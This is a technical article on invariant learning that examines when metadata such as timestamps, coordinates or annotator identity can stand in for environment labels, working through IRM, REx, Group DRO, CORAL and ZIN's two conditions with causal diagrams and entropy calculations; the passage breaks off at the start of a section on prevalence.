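# Time, location and other metadata as substitutes for environment labels in invariant learning

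## Background: shortcuts, environments and invariant prediction

Invariant learning methods train a machine-learning model to rely on features whose relation to the label (the answer the model has to predict) stays the same across the conditions of data collection. Most of these methods require a record of the condition each training example came from, such as the hospital, country or year. Many data sets lack that record but nearly always include metadata, such as timestamps or coordinates, which researchers have tried to use instead.

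### Cows on grass, camels on sand

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard illustration of a shortcut, a thought experiment in which an image classifier is trained on photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand in green pasture and most of the camels in desert. The classifier can lower its training error by labelling green scenes as cows and beige scenes as camels, so it fails on easy photographs of cows on a beach.

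The camel part of the example is invented, but the cow part has a basis in fact. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran photographs of cows through a commercial image tagger. It tagged a cow in an alpine pasture as "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For two photographs of cows by the sea, "cow" was not among the top five tags, which included "water" and "beach".

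They also measured the problem on images from camera traps (cameras triggered by heat or motion) at 20 sites in the American Southwest. A classifier trained on ten of the sites misclassified 19.06% of new images from those sites and 41.04% of images from nine sites not used in training. The overall mix of species was similar in both sets, so it probably does not explain the gap. Cropping every image to the animal lowered the error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the second was still more than double the first, so background scenery explains only part of the gap.

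A feature like the grass becomes a shortcut once a trained model relies on it. Shortcuts are hard to notice under the training conditions. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier findings that models with similar accuracy under those conditions can differ widely outside them. Shortcuts are also a concern for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. A system that has learned a cue that merely coincided with the intended goal can pass every test and then fail in situations where following the cue no longer serves that goal.

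### Environments and features

An environment, which many papers call a "domain", is a condition of data collection, such as a hospital, a country or a period. Each environment $e$ has its own distribution $P_e(X, Y)$ of inputs $X$ and labels $Y$. In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, 80% of the cows in one environment stand in green pasture, compared with 90% in another, because the second photographer worked in a different country. The link between cows and grass is strong in both environments but varies in strength, while the link between cows and their shape stays the same.

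A feature is invariant if its relation to the label is the same in every environment, and spurious if that relation changes between environments.

The contrast is visible only while the two sets of photographs are kept separate. Pooling them in equal parts and shuffling produces a single set in which 85% of the cows stand on grass, with no sign that the percentage differed between the original sets. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that shuffling is routine. The handwritten digits in the NIST collection came from different writers under different conditions, but the popular MNIST data set, derived from it, mixes the writers so that the training and test sets are similar.

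### Causal diagrams and d-separation

The later theory uses causal diagrams, and a small one is enough to introduce them. Arjovsky and colleagues also built a test problem, Colored MNIST, from the MNIST digits. The label is 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, except that the experimenters flip it at random in a quarter of cases. They then colour each digit red or green to match the label, with a reliability that depends on the environment: 80% in one training environment, 90% in the other, 10% at test time. Drawn with an arrow from each cause to its effect, this is

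shape → label → colour ← environment.

In the causal graph, shape is a parent of the label and colour is a child. A classifier that uses only shape is right 75% of the time in every environment. Ordinary training tends to favour colour because a classifier that uses only colour is right 85% of the time on the pooled training data, but that classifier is right only 10% of the time on the test data.

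A path between two variables is any chain of arrows that joins them, whichever way the arrows point. Whether a path carries information depends on which variables one already knows, or "conditions on". Conditioning on a variable in the middle of a path blocks the path, unless that variable is a collider, where two arrows meet head to head, as they do at colour. A collider blocks the path by default, and conditioning on it, or on anything downstream of it, removes that block. A set of variables d-separates two others if it blocks every path between them, and the two are then statistically independent given the set.

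Both parts of the rule apply to the digits. The only path from environment to label runs through colour, where the arrows collide, so the environment carries no information about the label, whether or not one knows the shape. Once one knows the colour, the environment does carry information about the label, because a green digit has label 1 with probability 80% in the first environment and 90% in the second. If the second environment also contained more high digits, there would be another path, environment → shape → label, which knowing the shape would block.

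In these diagrams, a variable is independent of everything that is not downstream of it, given its parents. So the parents of the label d-separate it from the environment, provided that the environment is neither a parent of the label nor one of its effects. For this reason, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, define the invariant features as the direct causes of the label. Before deep learning took up the idea, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, collected all the models whose predictions held up equally well across several experimental settings, and showed that the causal model is among them with high probability.

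### The invariance condition

A deep network does not receive "shape" and "colour" as ready-made variables. It receives pixels and computes a representation $\Phi(X)$ from them, on top of which a classifier $w$ produces the prediction. Invariance is then a demand on the representation: the label should be independent of the environment given the representation,

$$Y \perp E \mid \Phi(X),$$

or, in other words, $P_e(Y \mid \Phi(X))$ should be the same for every environment $e$. The condition alone does not make a representation useful. One that throws away the whole input satisfies it whenever the labels are equally common everywhere, so every method pairs the condition with a demand for accuracy.

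Arjovsky and colleagues use a slightly weaker condition, in which a single classifier on top of $\Phi$ must be the best one in every environment at once. For the usual losses, this requires only the average of $Y$ given $\Phi(X)$ to be the same across environments. In their numerical example, a cause $X_1$ has variance $\sigma^2$, the target $Y$ is $X_1$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and an effect $X_2$ is $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. The two training environments have $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$. A regression of $Y$ on $X_1$ has coefficient 1 in both. A regression on $X_2$ has coefficient 0.952 in the first and 0.976 in the second, and a regression on both variables divides its weight between them differently in each. Only the regression on $X_1$ would still work in an environment where $X_2$ takes an absurd value. But the variance of $Y$ given $X_1$ is twice as large in the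 second environment as in the first, so the full distribution of $Y$ given $X_1$ differs, and the strict condition fails even though the weaker one holds. With class labels, the two conditions are equivalent because the averages are the class probabilities.

Invariant learning aims for a low worst-case loss, $\max_e R^e(f)$, where $R^e(f)$ is the average loss of the predictor $f$ in environment $e$ and the maximum runs over all environments, including unsampled ones. Toyota and Fukumizu (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, proved that under certain conditions the most accurate invariant predictor on the training environments also attains the lowest worst-case loss. Two of the conditions are that the training environments together cover the whole range of the invariant features, and that any representation invariant across the training environments is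 invariant across all environments. Toyota and Fukumizu concede that the second is not true in general. For example, if 80% of the cows stood on grass in both countries, and the camels' backgrounds matched as well, grass would appear invariant, and no method could tell otherwise from those two environments alone.

### The training objectives

Empirical risk minimization (ERM) is ordinary training. It minimizes the average loss over the pooled examples and makes no use of environments.

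Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is the method that Arjovsky and colleagues proposed. It minimizes the summed loss over the training environments under the constraint just described:

$$\min_{\Phi, w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to } w \text{ minimizing } R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \text{ over } \bar{w} \text{, for every } e.$$

Each constraint is an optimization problem of its own, which makes the whole hard to solve. The practical version, IRMv1, fixes the classifier at the number 1.0 and adds a penalty:

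$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_e \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \, \lVert \nabla_{w \mid w=1.0} R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \rVert^2 \right].$$

The gradient in the second term measures how much the loss in environment $e$ would change if the predictions were scaled slightly up or down. If it is zero in every environment, no rescaling of the classifier would lower the loss in any of them, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily departures from this condition are penalized. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) turns the cows and camels into a synthetic problem in which the background signal is a hundred times stronger than the animal signal and matches the animal in 95%, 97% or 99% of cases, depending on the environment. The paper warns that penalties computed from training error, including IRM's, may accept a solution that uses the background.

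Risk extrapolation (REx), which *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) introduced, penalizes unequal losses. Its usual form minimizes

$$\sum_e R^e(\theta) + \beta \, \mathrm{Var}(R^1(\theta), \dots, R^m(\theta)),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $m$ for the number of environments; with $\beta = 0$ it reduces to ERM. A model that uses colour on the digits has a lower loss in the 90% environment than in the 80% one, and the variance term counts against it. The weak point is that losses can differ for innocent reasons. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) notes that even a truly invariant predictor need not have the same loss everywhere, and REx does poorly when some environments are simply noisier than others.

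Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) minimizes the loss of the worst group, $\min_\theta \max_g R^g(\theta)$. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) defines a group as a combination of a label and a spurious attribute. One of its data sets has 4,795 photographs of birds, of which only 56 show a waterbird against a land background. Those 56 have little effect on the average loss, but Group DRO minimizes their loss whenever it is the highest of any group. Defining such groups requires more than an environment label, because somebody must already know what the shortcut is. Arjovsky and colleagues object that if the groups are just environments, the method amounts to ERM with some reweighting of the environments. In their numerical example, no reweighting removes the dependence on $X_2$.

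CORAL (correlation alignment) matches the statistics of learned features across data sets. *Deep CORAL* (Sun and Saenko, 2016) added to the training loss the squared distance between the features' covariance matrices on a labelled data set and on the unlabelled data set where the model would be used. Koh and colleagues use a version that matches both means and covariances across the training environments. This invariance differs from the condition above because it concerns the distribution of $\Phi(X)$ and ignores the label. If tumours are more common among one hospital's patients than another's, a good feature should have a different distribution at each hospital, but CORAL penalizes that difference.

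### Where a partition can come from

Every one of these objectives except ERM contains a sum, a variance, a maximum or a comparison over environments or groups, so it requires a partition of the training data into environments. Someone can record the partition while collecting the data. Lin and colleagues proved that computing it from the pooled inputs and labels is impossible in general without further assumptions.

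Metadata is a third option, between full environment labels and none. Lin and colleagues write $Z$ for such an auxiliary variable, and give as examples the time index of a series and the longitude and latitude of a satellite image. Metadata of this kind is common. The benchmark of Koh and colleagues records 323 camera traps, five hospitals, 51 laboratory batches and 2,586 product reviewers, along with the region and year of its satellite images. Medical images often come with the name of the scanner as well, and some data sets identify the annotator who supplied each label. Metadata is attractive because it costs less than environment labels. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026), which deals with the case where every label has to be bought, treats environment labels as about as expensive as target labels and uses the source of each sample as a noisy proxy for its environment label.

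The same metadata can be harmful as a model input. *T-JEPA* (2026) trains a model on satellite images to predict the representation of one image from another image of the same place taken on a different date. If both sides of the prediction include the coordinates and date, the model can match the metadata and ignore the images, so *T-JEPA* withholds the metadata from the target side.

A variable is not useful just because it was recorded. Splitting the cow and camel images by whether the camera's clock showed an odd or an even second gives two environments with the same share of cows on grass, so none of the objectives above would discourage a model from relying on the background.

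## Theory: the two conditions an auxiliary variable must meet

An auxiliary variable can fail because a spurious feature still looks stable across the groups it defines, as with odd and even seconds, or because the variable carries information about the label that the invariant features lack. Lin and colleagues formalized two conditions that rule out these faults for ZIN, their method for computing a partition from an auxiliary variable $Z$ during training. They proved, in a simplified setting, that the conditions are necessary and together sufficient for recovering the invariant features.

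### Two processes behind the same data

Lin and colleagues begin with two binary features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and a binary label $Y$. Half the data come from each of two environments, but nobody recorded which environment each example came from. In the pooled data, both features match the label in 63.75% of examples, only $X_1$ matches in 11.25%, only $X_2$ in 21.25%, and neither in 3.75%. Overall, $X_1$ matches the label in 75% of examples and $X_2$ in 85%.

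Two different processes produce exactly these percentages:

- $X_1$ is a fair coin toss, and $Y$ copies it with probability 75%. $X_2$ then copies $Y$ with probability 80% in one environment and 90% in the other. Here $X_1$ is invariant and $X_2$ is spurious.
- $X_2$ is a fair coin toss, and $Y$ copies it with probability 85%. $X_1$ then copies $Y$ with probability 80% in one environment and 70% in the other. Here $X_2$ is invariant and $X_1$ is spurious.

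The first process is Colored MNIST, with $X_1$ as the shape of the digit and $X_2$ as its colour. The second reverses their roles. An algorithm that receives only the pooled data must give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one of them.

Lin and colleagues also built the reversed version as an image data set and used it to test EIIL, a method from *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2021). EIIL uses a model trained in the ordinary way to infer a partition, and needs no metadata. Its test accuracy was 67.2% on Colored MNIST and 17.8% on the reversed version, while IRM, given the true environment labels, reached 66.4% and 84.7%. EIIL was biased toward shape, which happened to be the right feature for the first data set. Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?*, likewise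 found that methods which infer groups from the training data can leave a classifier dependent on spurious correlations.

The general impossibility proof reverses the causal order. Any joint distribution factors as $P(X_s)\,P(Y \mid X_s)\,P(X_v \mid Y, X_s)$, where $X_v$ stands for the invariant features and $X_s$ for the spurious ones. One can read this product as a process that draws the spurious features, lets them cause the label, and then draws the invariant features as effects. This process reproduces the pooled data exactly, with the roles of the invariant and spurious features exchanged. If there are several invariant features, exchanging one of them is enough.

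### The objective

ZIN attaches a value of $Z$ to every example. A function $\rho$ takes that value and returns $K$ weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, which are the shares of the example that go to each of $K$ environments. The user fixes $K$ in advance. The loss in environment $k$ is then a weighted average,

$$R_k(w, \Phi) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i \rho_k(z_i)\, \ell\big(w(\Phi(x_i)), y_i\big),$$

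where $\ell$ is the loss on one example and $n$ the number of examples. The full objective is

$$\min_{w, \Phi} \; \max_{\rho, w_1, \dots, w_K} \; R(w, \Phi) + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big[ R_k(w, \Phi) - R_k(w_k, \Phi) \big].$$

Each $w_k$ is a classifier fitted to environment $k$ alone, on top of the shared representation $\Phi$. The bracket measures how much the loss in that environment would fall if $w_k$ replaced the shared classifier. If one classifier is best in every environment, as IRM requires, every bracket is zero.

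The maximum over $\rho$ is the unusual part. Training adjusts the representation to lower the penalty and the partition to raise it, because a partition is useful only if the spurious features are unstable across it. *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model* (2024) describes this maximization as a search for the worst environment.

The objective becomes easier to read in terms of entropy. The conditional entropy $H(Y \mid \Phi)$ is the average uncertainty about the label that remains once one knows the representation. For the cross-entropy loss, it is also the lowest loss that any classifier can reach from $\Phi$. The weights add up to 1, so the losses $R_k(w, \Phi)$ add up to the overall loss $R(w, \Phi)$, and the score of a representation reduces to

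$$\hat{L}(\Phi) = H(Y \mid \Phi) + \lambda \, \max_\rho \big[ H(Y \mid \Phi) - H(Y \mid \Phi, \rho(Z)) \big].$$

The bracketed term, which we call the gap, is how much knowing the inferred environment would further reduce uncertainty about $Y$. If $\rho$ can assign each value of $Z$ its own environment, the largest gap is zero exactly when $Y$ is independent of $Z$ given $\Phi(X)$. This is the invariance condition $Y \perp E \mid \Phi(X)$ with $Z$ in place of $E$.

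### The conditions as entropies

The *invariance preserving* condition is that for every function $\rho$,

$$H(Y \mid X_v, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid X_v).$$

The *non-invariance distinguishing* condition is that for every spurious feature $X_s^k$ there are a function $\rho$ and a constant $C > 0$ with

$$H(Y \mid X_s^k) - H(Y \mid X_s^k, \rho(Z)) \geq C.$$

The preserving condition ensures that the invariant features incur no penalty, whatever partition training finds. Because $\rho(Z)$ cannot carry more information than $Z$, this condition is equivalent to $Y \perp Z \mid X_v$, as Tan, Lin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information*. The distinguishing condition ensures that each spurious feature incurs a penalty under at least one partition, which may differ between features.

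### The example in numbers

Lin and colleagues do not calculate entropies for their example, but its probabilities determine them. The figures in this subsection are such a calculation, in bits, and not results from their paper. They use the process in which $X_1$ is invariant, with four choices of $Z$:

- the true environment;
- a coin toss unrelated to anything else;
- the identity of the annotator, supposing that two annotators labelled half the examples each, that the recorded label departs from $X_1$ in 15% of cases for one and 35% for the other, and that $X_2$ copies the recorded label equally often for both;
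- the label itself.

| Features kept | Loss | Gap, Z = environment | Gap, Z = coin toss | Gap, Z = annotator | Gap, Z = label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| X₁ (invariant) | 0.811 | 0 | 0 | 0.039 | 0.811 |
| X₂ (spurious) | 0.610 | 0.014 | 0 | 0 | 0.610 |
| Both | 0.511 | 0.012 | 0 | 0.023 | 0.511 |
| Best choice at a high penalty weight | | X₁ | Both | X₂ | Both |

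With the true environment as $Z$, keeping only the invariant feature $X_1$ scores 0.811 at any penalty weight, while keeping both features scores $0.511 + 0.0123\lambda$. $X_1$ alone has the lowest score only if $\lambda$ exceeds about 24, because a smaller penalty doesn't outweigh the accuracy that the spurious feature $X_2$ adds. In the reversed process, the losses are the same, but $X_2$ has a gap of 0 and the pair has a gap of 0.0056, so $X_2$ alone has the lowest score once $\lambda$ exceeds about 17.5. The pooled features and labels are identical in the two cases, and only $Z$ differs.

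The required weight depends heavily on how much the environments differ. If $X_2$ copied the label with probability 84% in one environment and 86% in the other, instead of 80% and 90%, the gap for the pair would shrink to about 0.0005 bits, and $\lambda$ would have to exceed about 620. A small difference between environments therefore satisfies the distinguishing condition but may be of little use in practice.

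The coin toss meets the preserving condition but fails the distinguishing one. Every gap is zero, so $\lambda$ has no effect and the model keeps both features, as in ordinary training. Lin and colleagues prove more generally that a spurious feature that looks invariant under every partition adds no penalty and lowers the loss, so the solution includes it. Their proof assumes that if two features each have no gap on their own, they also have none when combined.

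*Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026) proposes a quick test for useless environment labels. It measures the mutual information between the environment and each input feature (the amount of information one carries about the other), and treats a maximum below 0.05 nats, about 0.07 bits, as a sign that its own invariance penalty will do nothing. The test would correctly reject the coin toss, but it is too strict for ZIN's penalty. In the example, each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1 in both environments, so neither feature alone carries any information about the environment, and the test would also reject the true environment label. ZIN's penalty depends instead on whether the environment carries information about the label given the spurious feature.

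Splitting the data by annotator violates the preserving condition and gives a worse result than splitting by coin toss. The relation between $X_1$ and the recorded label differs between the two annotators, so the penalty falls on $X_1$, the invariant feature. The relation between $X_2$ and the label is the same for both, so the spurious feature $X_2$ is not penalized. Raising the penalty weight $\lambda$ does not help, because once it exceeds about 4, the best choice under the penalized objective is to use $X_2$ alone.

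If $Z$ is the label, an environment can contain only one class, and a classifier fitted to that environment predicts correctly without using any features. The gap then equals the loss, and the score becomes $(1 + \lambda) H(Y \mid \Phi)$, which is the ordinary training loss multiplied by a constant, so the model again keeps both features. Lin and colleagues write that breaking the preserving condition excludes invariant features. That happens in the annotator example, but here the model keeps the invariant feature along with the spurious one. Their formal statement, that some other set of features scores better than the invariant ones, covers both outcomes.

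### Why the conditions suffice

The main theorem assumes that the model receives the features as separate variables and that $\Phi$ is a mask that keeps some and discards the rest. The proof shows that every incorrect mask has a higher score than the correct one.

The first case is a mask that includes a spurious feature. That feature alone has a gap of at least $C$, by the distinguishing condition. Lin and colleagues then assume that at least a fraction $\delta$ of this gap remains when other features are added. The penalty is thus at least $\lambda \delta C$, and a large enough $\lambda$ makes the mask's score higher than that of the invariant features, whose penalty is zero by the preserving condition.

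A mask that leaves out an invariant feature and includes no spurious one may also incur no penalty, so the proof relies on its higher loss instead. Lin and colleagues ensure the loss is higher by assuming that each feature lowers the uncertainty about the label by at least $\gamma$ beyond what any other feature provides. As worded, this assumption rules out any two features that duplicate each other. Tan and colleagues assume only that leaving out part of $X_v$ raises the uncertainty about the label by at least $\gamma$, which is all the proof needs.

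The remaining assumption is that the classifiers are flexible enough to come within $\epsilon$ of the lowest possible loss, for any $\epsilon > 0$. The theorem then holds for penalty weights in the range

$$\frac{H(Y) + \tfrac{1}{2}\delta C}{\delta C - 4\epsilon} - \frac{1}{2} \;\leq\; \lambda \;\leq\; \frac{\gamma}{4\epsilon} - \frac{1}{2}.$$

The lower limit on $\lambda$ ensures that the penalty outweighs the accuracy gained from a spurious feature. The upper limit keeps the fitting errors, which $\lambda$ also multiplies, from outweighing the contribution of a weak invariant feature.

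In the worked example, the lower limit is about 81 even with perfect fitting, while the exact threshold is 24. The limit is higher because the proof allows for a spurious feature that removes all uncertainty about the label (one bit), but $X_2$ removes only 0.3 bits of the uncertainty that remains after $X_1$.

The paper also gives a bound on $\epsilon$ that is supposed to guarantee that a suitable $\lambda$ exists, $\epsilon < C\gamma\delta / (4\gamma + 2C\delta H(Y))$. This appears to be a misprint. Setting the lower limit below the upper one gives

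$$\epsilon < \frac{C\gamma\delta}{4\gamma + 2C\delta + 4H(Y)},$$

which in the example is about ten times stricter. The theorem survives, since it assumes that $\epsilon$ can be as small as one likes. But the corrected figure shows how demanding the guarantee is: even with two binary features, the fitted classifiers must come within about 0.0003 bits of the best possible loss.

Work on recorded environments arrives at similar pairs of requirements. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) makes two assumptions and shows that both are necessary. Without one, some incomplete sets of the label's causes also pass as invariant, and without the other, some sets that contain effects of the label also pass. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) requires that omitting an invariant feature itself breaks invariance, and that spurious features never exactly compensate for the omission.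 ZIN does not need the first of these requirements because its loss term already penalizes an incomplete set.

Checking the preserving condition directly is awkward because it involves the invariant features, which are still unknown. Tan and colleagues prove that the condition holds if $Z$ is independent of the label $Y$, a test that involves only those two variables. The proof assumes that the data follow a causal graph and that every independence in the data reflects the structure of the graph (an assumption known as faithfulness). Under faithfulness, a variable independent of the label can be neither a direct cause nor an effect of it, so the label's parents d-separate the two.

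The argument fails without faithfulness. Suppose the label records whether two fair coins match. Each coin is independent of the label, but once the first coin is known, the second determines the label. Independence from the label also does not ensure the distinguishing condition, since an irrelevant coin toss is independent of the label but fails that condition.

### Labels, row numbers and timestamps

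Lin and colleagues show in a corollary that a partition breaks the preserving condition if it encodes the label, the input and label together, or the example's index (its row number in the data set). In each case the label can be recovered from the partition, so no uncertainty about the label remains for the invariant features to explain. The index case covers EIIL, which gives each training example its own free weight.

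An exact timestamp can also act as an index, although this is an inference from the corollary that Lin and colleagues do not draw. If no two examples share a timestamp, an unrestricted $\rho$ can memorize the label for each timestamp and assign all examples with label 0 to one environment and all examples with label 1 to another. The score is then the same as when $Z$ equals the label, and the method falls back to ordinary training. This can happen even if the time of recording has no real connection with the label. The preserving condition may therefore hold for the population but fail on the training sample, which is the data used to fit $\rho$. Exact coordinates and patient numbers carry the same risk.

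Even partial memorization can cause problems. Suppose that 10,000 examples from the process above were recorded over 100 days, that the day is unrelated to any other variable, and that $\rho$ assigns each day to its own environment. By the usual large-sample approximation, chance variation between days would produce a gap of about 0.014 bits for the invariant feature. That is as large as the real gap for the spurious feature when $Z$ is the true environment.

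Lin and colleagues' experiments limit the problem by using a small neural network for $\rho$, with 32 hidden units per layer, and setting $K$ to 2 by default. A small network's output tends to vary smoothly with time, so it cannot easily switch back and forth between neighbouring instants. Rounding the timestamp to the month or year would have a similar effect. One could also measure the gap on examples not used to fit $\rho$, where a partition that only memorized labels would show no gap.

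### Mixed features and the number of environments

The theorem assumes that the features are given separately, as in a spreadsheet with one column for shape and one for colour. Lin and colleagues extend it to inputs that are linear mixtures, $X = W[X_v; X_s]$, where $W$ is an unknown matrix that still allows the invariant features to be recovered from $X$. The label is a linear function of $X_v$ plus noise, the loss is the squared error, and both $\Phi$ and the classifier are linear. With a mixture, a representation can include an arbitrarily small amount of a spurious feature, which makes the penalty arbitrarily small too. The linear result therefore requires the penalty to be exactly zero.

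The result also requires $\rho$ to assign each example to exactly one environment and to produce enough of them. If the input has $d$ dimensions and $\Phi$ has rank $r$ (it keeps $r$ independent combinations of the inputs), the number of environments must satisfy

$$K > d - r + \frac{d}{r}.$$

The environments must also lie in "linear general position", a condition from the original IRM paper that requires them to differ in enough directions that their constraints do not repeat one another. For $d = 10$, the formula gives at least 8 environments when $r = 5$ and at least 20 when $r = 1$. If $\Phi$ discards anything, $d - r$ is at least 1 and $d/r$ is more than 1, so the minimum is at least three. The linear guarantee therefore does not cover the default of $K = 2$ or any auxiliary variable with only two values, such as which of two scanners was used. The condition is sufficient but not necessary,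 so two environments may still work, as they do in the binary example.

If only some environments are usable, even more must be collected. *Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance* (2023) considers a method that must select a suitable subset of the available environments, and multiplies the same formula by a factor that grows as the permitted risk of failure falls.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, derived a different count of the environments needed for a linear model with normally distributed features. With $k$ invariant dimensions out of $d$, their main condition requires at least $d - k + 1$ environments, or 6 for $d = 10$ and $k = 5$. Fewer can be enough if the spurious features vary in only a few directions. They stress that the number of environments matters less than how much the environments differ. In a structured version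 of their model, the number of examples needed per environment is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so doubling the difference cuts it to a quarter.

Zhou and colleagues also distinguish whether the data determine the invariant features from whether an algorithm can find them in reasonable time. Assuming that a certain search problem is hard, they construct cases with as few as two environments in which an exhaustive search succeeds with a moderate number of examples but no efficient algorithm does. In their simulations, the best efficient method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search. These are worst cases, and their paper lists several kinds of structure that make the problem tractable. Still, the same reservation applies to ZIN's theorem, which establishes which of the $2^d$ possible masks has the lowest score but not whether training will reach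 it.

### Nonlinear features and the practical algorithm

Neither result covers a deep network that extracts features from pixels. Lin and colleagues say that they have no guarantee for general nonlinear feature extractors, and that the problem is open for IRM even when the environments are known. For images, then, the two conditions can guide the choice of $Z$, but whether the method works has to be tested by experiment.

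The algorithm they run also differs from the one they analyse. It replaces the classifiers $w_k$ with a gradient penalty like that of IRMv1 and splits training into two stages. In the first stage, the model minimizes the ordinary loss while $\rho$ maximizes the penalty on that model. In the second stage, $\rho$ stays fixed and the model minimizes the sum of the loss and the penalty.

In the theorem, by contrast, $\rho$ can differ for each candidate mask. A fixed partition has to expose all the spurious features at once, including any that the first-stage model did not use. If one shortcut changed with the season and another with the year, a split into two environments chosen to expose the first might not expose the second. Lin and colleagues criticize EIIL for depending on its first-stage model, but their own implementation shares some of that dependence, although restricting $\rho$ to $Z$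 limits the partitions it can produce.

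## Theory: which metadata meet the conditions

The invariant features are unknown before training, but knowing how the data arose is often enough to tell whether the preserving condition holds. Lin and colleagues restate the condition in terms of a causal diagram, where either the invariant features must d-separate $Z$ from the label or no path may connect the two. They also require $Z$ to be correlated with some variable in the diagram, which excludes random noise such as coin tosses. They advise using as much metadata as possible within these limits.

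### Valid and invalid diagrams

In the diagrams below, $X_v$ and $X_s$ are the invariant and spurious features as before, $H$ is a hidden variable, and $R$ records whether an example enters the data set.

| Role of Z | Diagram | Preserving condition |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on a cause of the label | $Z \to X_v \to Y \to X_s$ | Holds |
| Acts on a spurious feature | $X_v \to Y \to X_s \leftarrow Z$ | Holds |
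| Shares a hidden cause with a spurious feature | $X_v \to Y \to X_s \leftarrow H \to Z$ | Holds |
| Direct cause of the label | $X_v \to Y \leftarrow Z$ | Fails |
| Effect of the label | $X_v \to Y \to Z$ | Fails |
| Shares a hidden cause with the label | $X_v \to Y \leftarrow H \to Z$ | Fails |
| Affects selection, as does the label | $X_v \to Y \to R \leftarrow Z$ | Fails |

Lin and colleagues explicitly exclude metadata that are parents or children of the label, but indirect effects of the label also fail the conditions. For example, suppose a disease leaves patients too weak to stand, so staff X-ray them with a portable machine. The type of machine then provides information about the disease that the disease's causes do not.

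The first two diagrams both satisfy the preserving condition, but the first is much less useful. Take the earlier example with two binary features, and let $Z$ change only how common the invariant feature is, so that $X_1 = 1$ in 30% of one environment and 70% of the other. In both environments, $Y$ equals $X_1$ with probability 75%, and $X_2$ equals $Y$ with probability 85%. Among examples with $X_2 = 1$, the label is 1 in 79% of cases in the first environment and 89% in the second, so $X_2$ alone incurs a penalty. Among examples with $X_1 = X_2 = 1$, the label is 1 in 94% of cases in both environments. The pair incurs no penalty and predicts better than $X_1$ alone, so ZIN keeps the spurious feature. The identifiability theorem excludes this case by assuming that part of a spurious feature's penalty remains when other features are added. In the second diagram, some of the penalty normally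 remains because $X_s$ is a collider, and conditioning on it opens the path from $Z$ to the label.

Selection is easy to overlook because no single example shows signs of it. For example, an archive might keep every image taken before 2015, but from then on keep every image of a diseased patient and only one in ten of healthy patients. Among archived patients whose invariant features imply a 20% risk, 20% of the earlier ones would have the disease and 71% of the later ones, so the year would fail as $Z$. Selection would not break the condition if it depended only on the year and the invariant features, or if the archive discarded healthy patients at the same rate in every year.

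### Invariant causal prediction and nonstationary data

Similar rules existed before ZIN. Invariant causal prediction (Peters et al.) tests, for every subset of the predictors, whether the distribution of the target given that subset is the same in all environments. It returns the predictors common to all the subsets that pass. The environments may differ through interventions on any variable except the target.

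For data from a single source, they allow the user to split the examples by any variable that is not downstream of the target, such as one that precedes it in time. Any function of that variable also works, so the user may split by year instead of exact date. They also allow a split by a direct cause of the target if that cause is among the predictors. Lin and colleagues do not make this exception, and it would seldom help an image classifier, because the timestamp is not normally one of its inputs.

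A variable that precedes the label cannot be its effect, but the two may still share a hidden cause. For example, a patient's income, which an X-ray does not show, can influence both the choice of hospital and the risk of disease. Peters and colleagues mostly assume that no such hidden variable influences the label.

When the split is useless, ZIN keeps every feature, while invariant causal prediction tends to return no predictors. Under its assumptions, invariant causal prediction also keeps the chance of including a false cause below a level the user sets. This makes it safer, but the number of subsets it must test doubles with each added predictor, and the predictors must be separate variables rather than pixels.

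Causal discovery is the attempt to infer the causal diagram itself from data. *Causal Discovery from Heterogeneous/Nonstationary Data with Independent Changes* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) uses time or the environment's number as a surrogate for unmeasured factors that changed. Time may stand for economic policy in stock prices or for the subject's attention in brain scans, but the paper does not claim that time itself is a cause in any substantial sense. Its method, CD-NOD, adds the surrogate $C$ to the observed variables. For each observed variable, it then looks for a set of other variables that makes the variable independent of $C$ when conditioned on. If no such set exists, the mechanism that produces the variable has changed.

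This is close to a test of the preserving condition when it is applied to the label. If every set fails for the label, time is not admissible.

The surrogate can also reveal the direction of an arrow. In a version of Colored MNIST where 70% of the labels are 1 in both environments, the label is independent of the environment unless one conditions on colour, while colour depends on the environment whatever one conditions on. Given that colour and label are adjacent, CD-NOD's rules then orient the arrow from label to colour, which marks colour as an effect. In the standard version, the two labels are equally common, so each colour makes up half of both environments. Colour on its own is then independent of the environment, and CD-NOD would wrongly conclude that colour's mechanism had not changed.

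The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. Any hidden common cause must be a function of the environment or a smooth function of time, the data must be free of selection bias, and the independences in the data must reflect the diagram. The method also needs each variable in its own column, so it can help with a spreadsheet of clinical measurements but not directly with images.

### When prevalence differs between environments

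In medical imaging, the disease often causes the visible signs in the image, so the image may contain no direct cause of the label.

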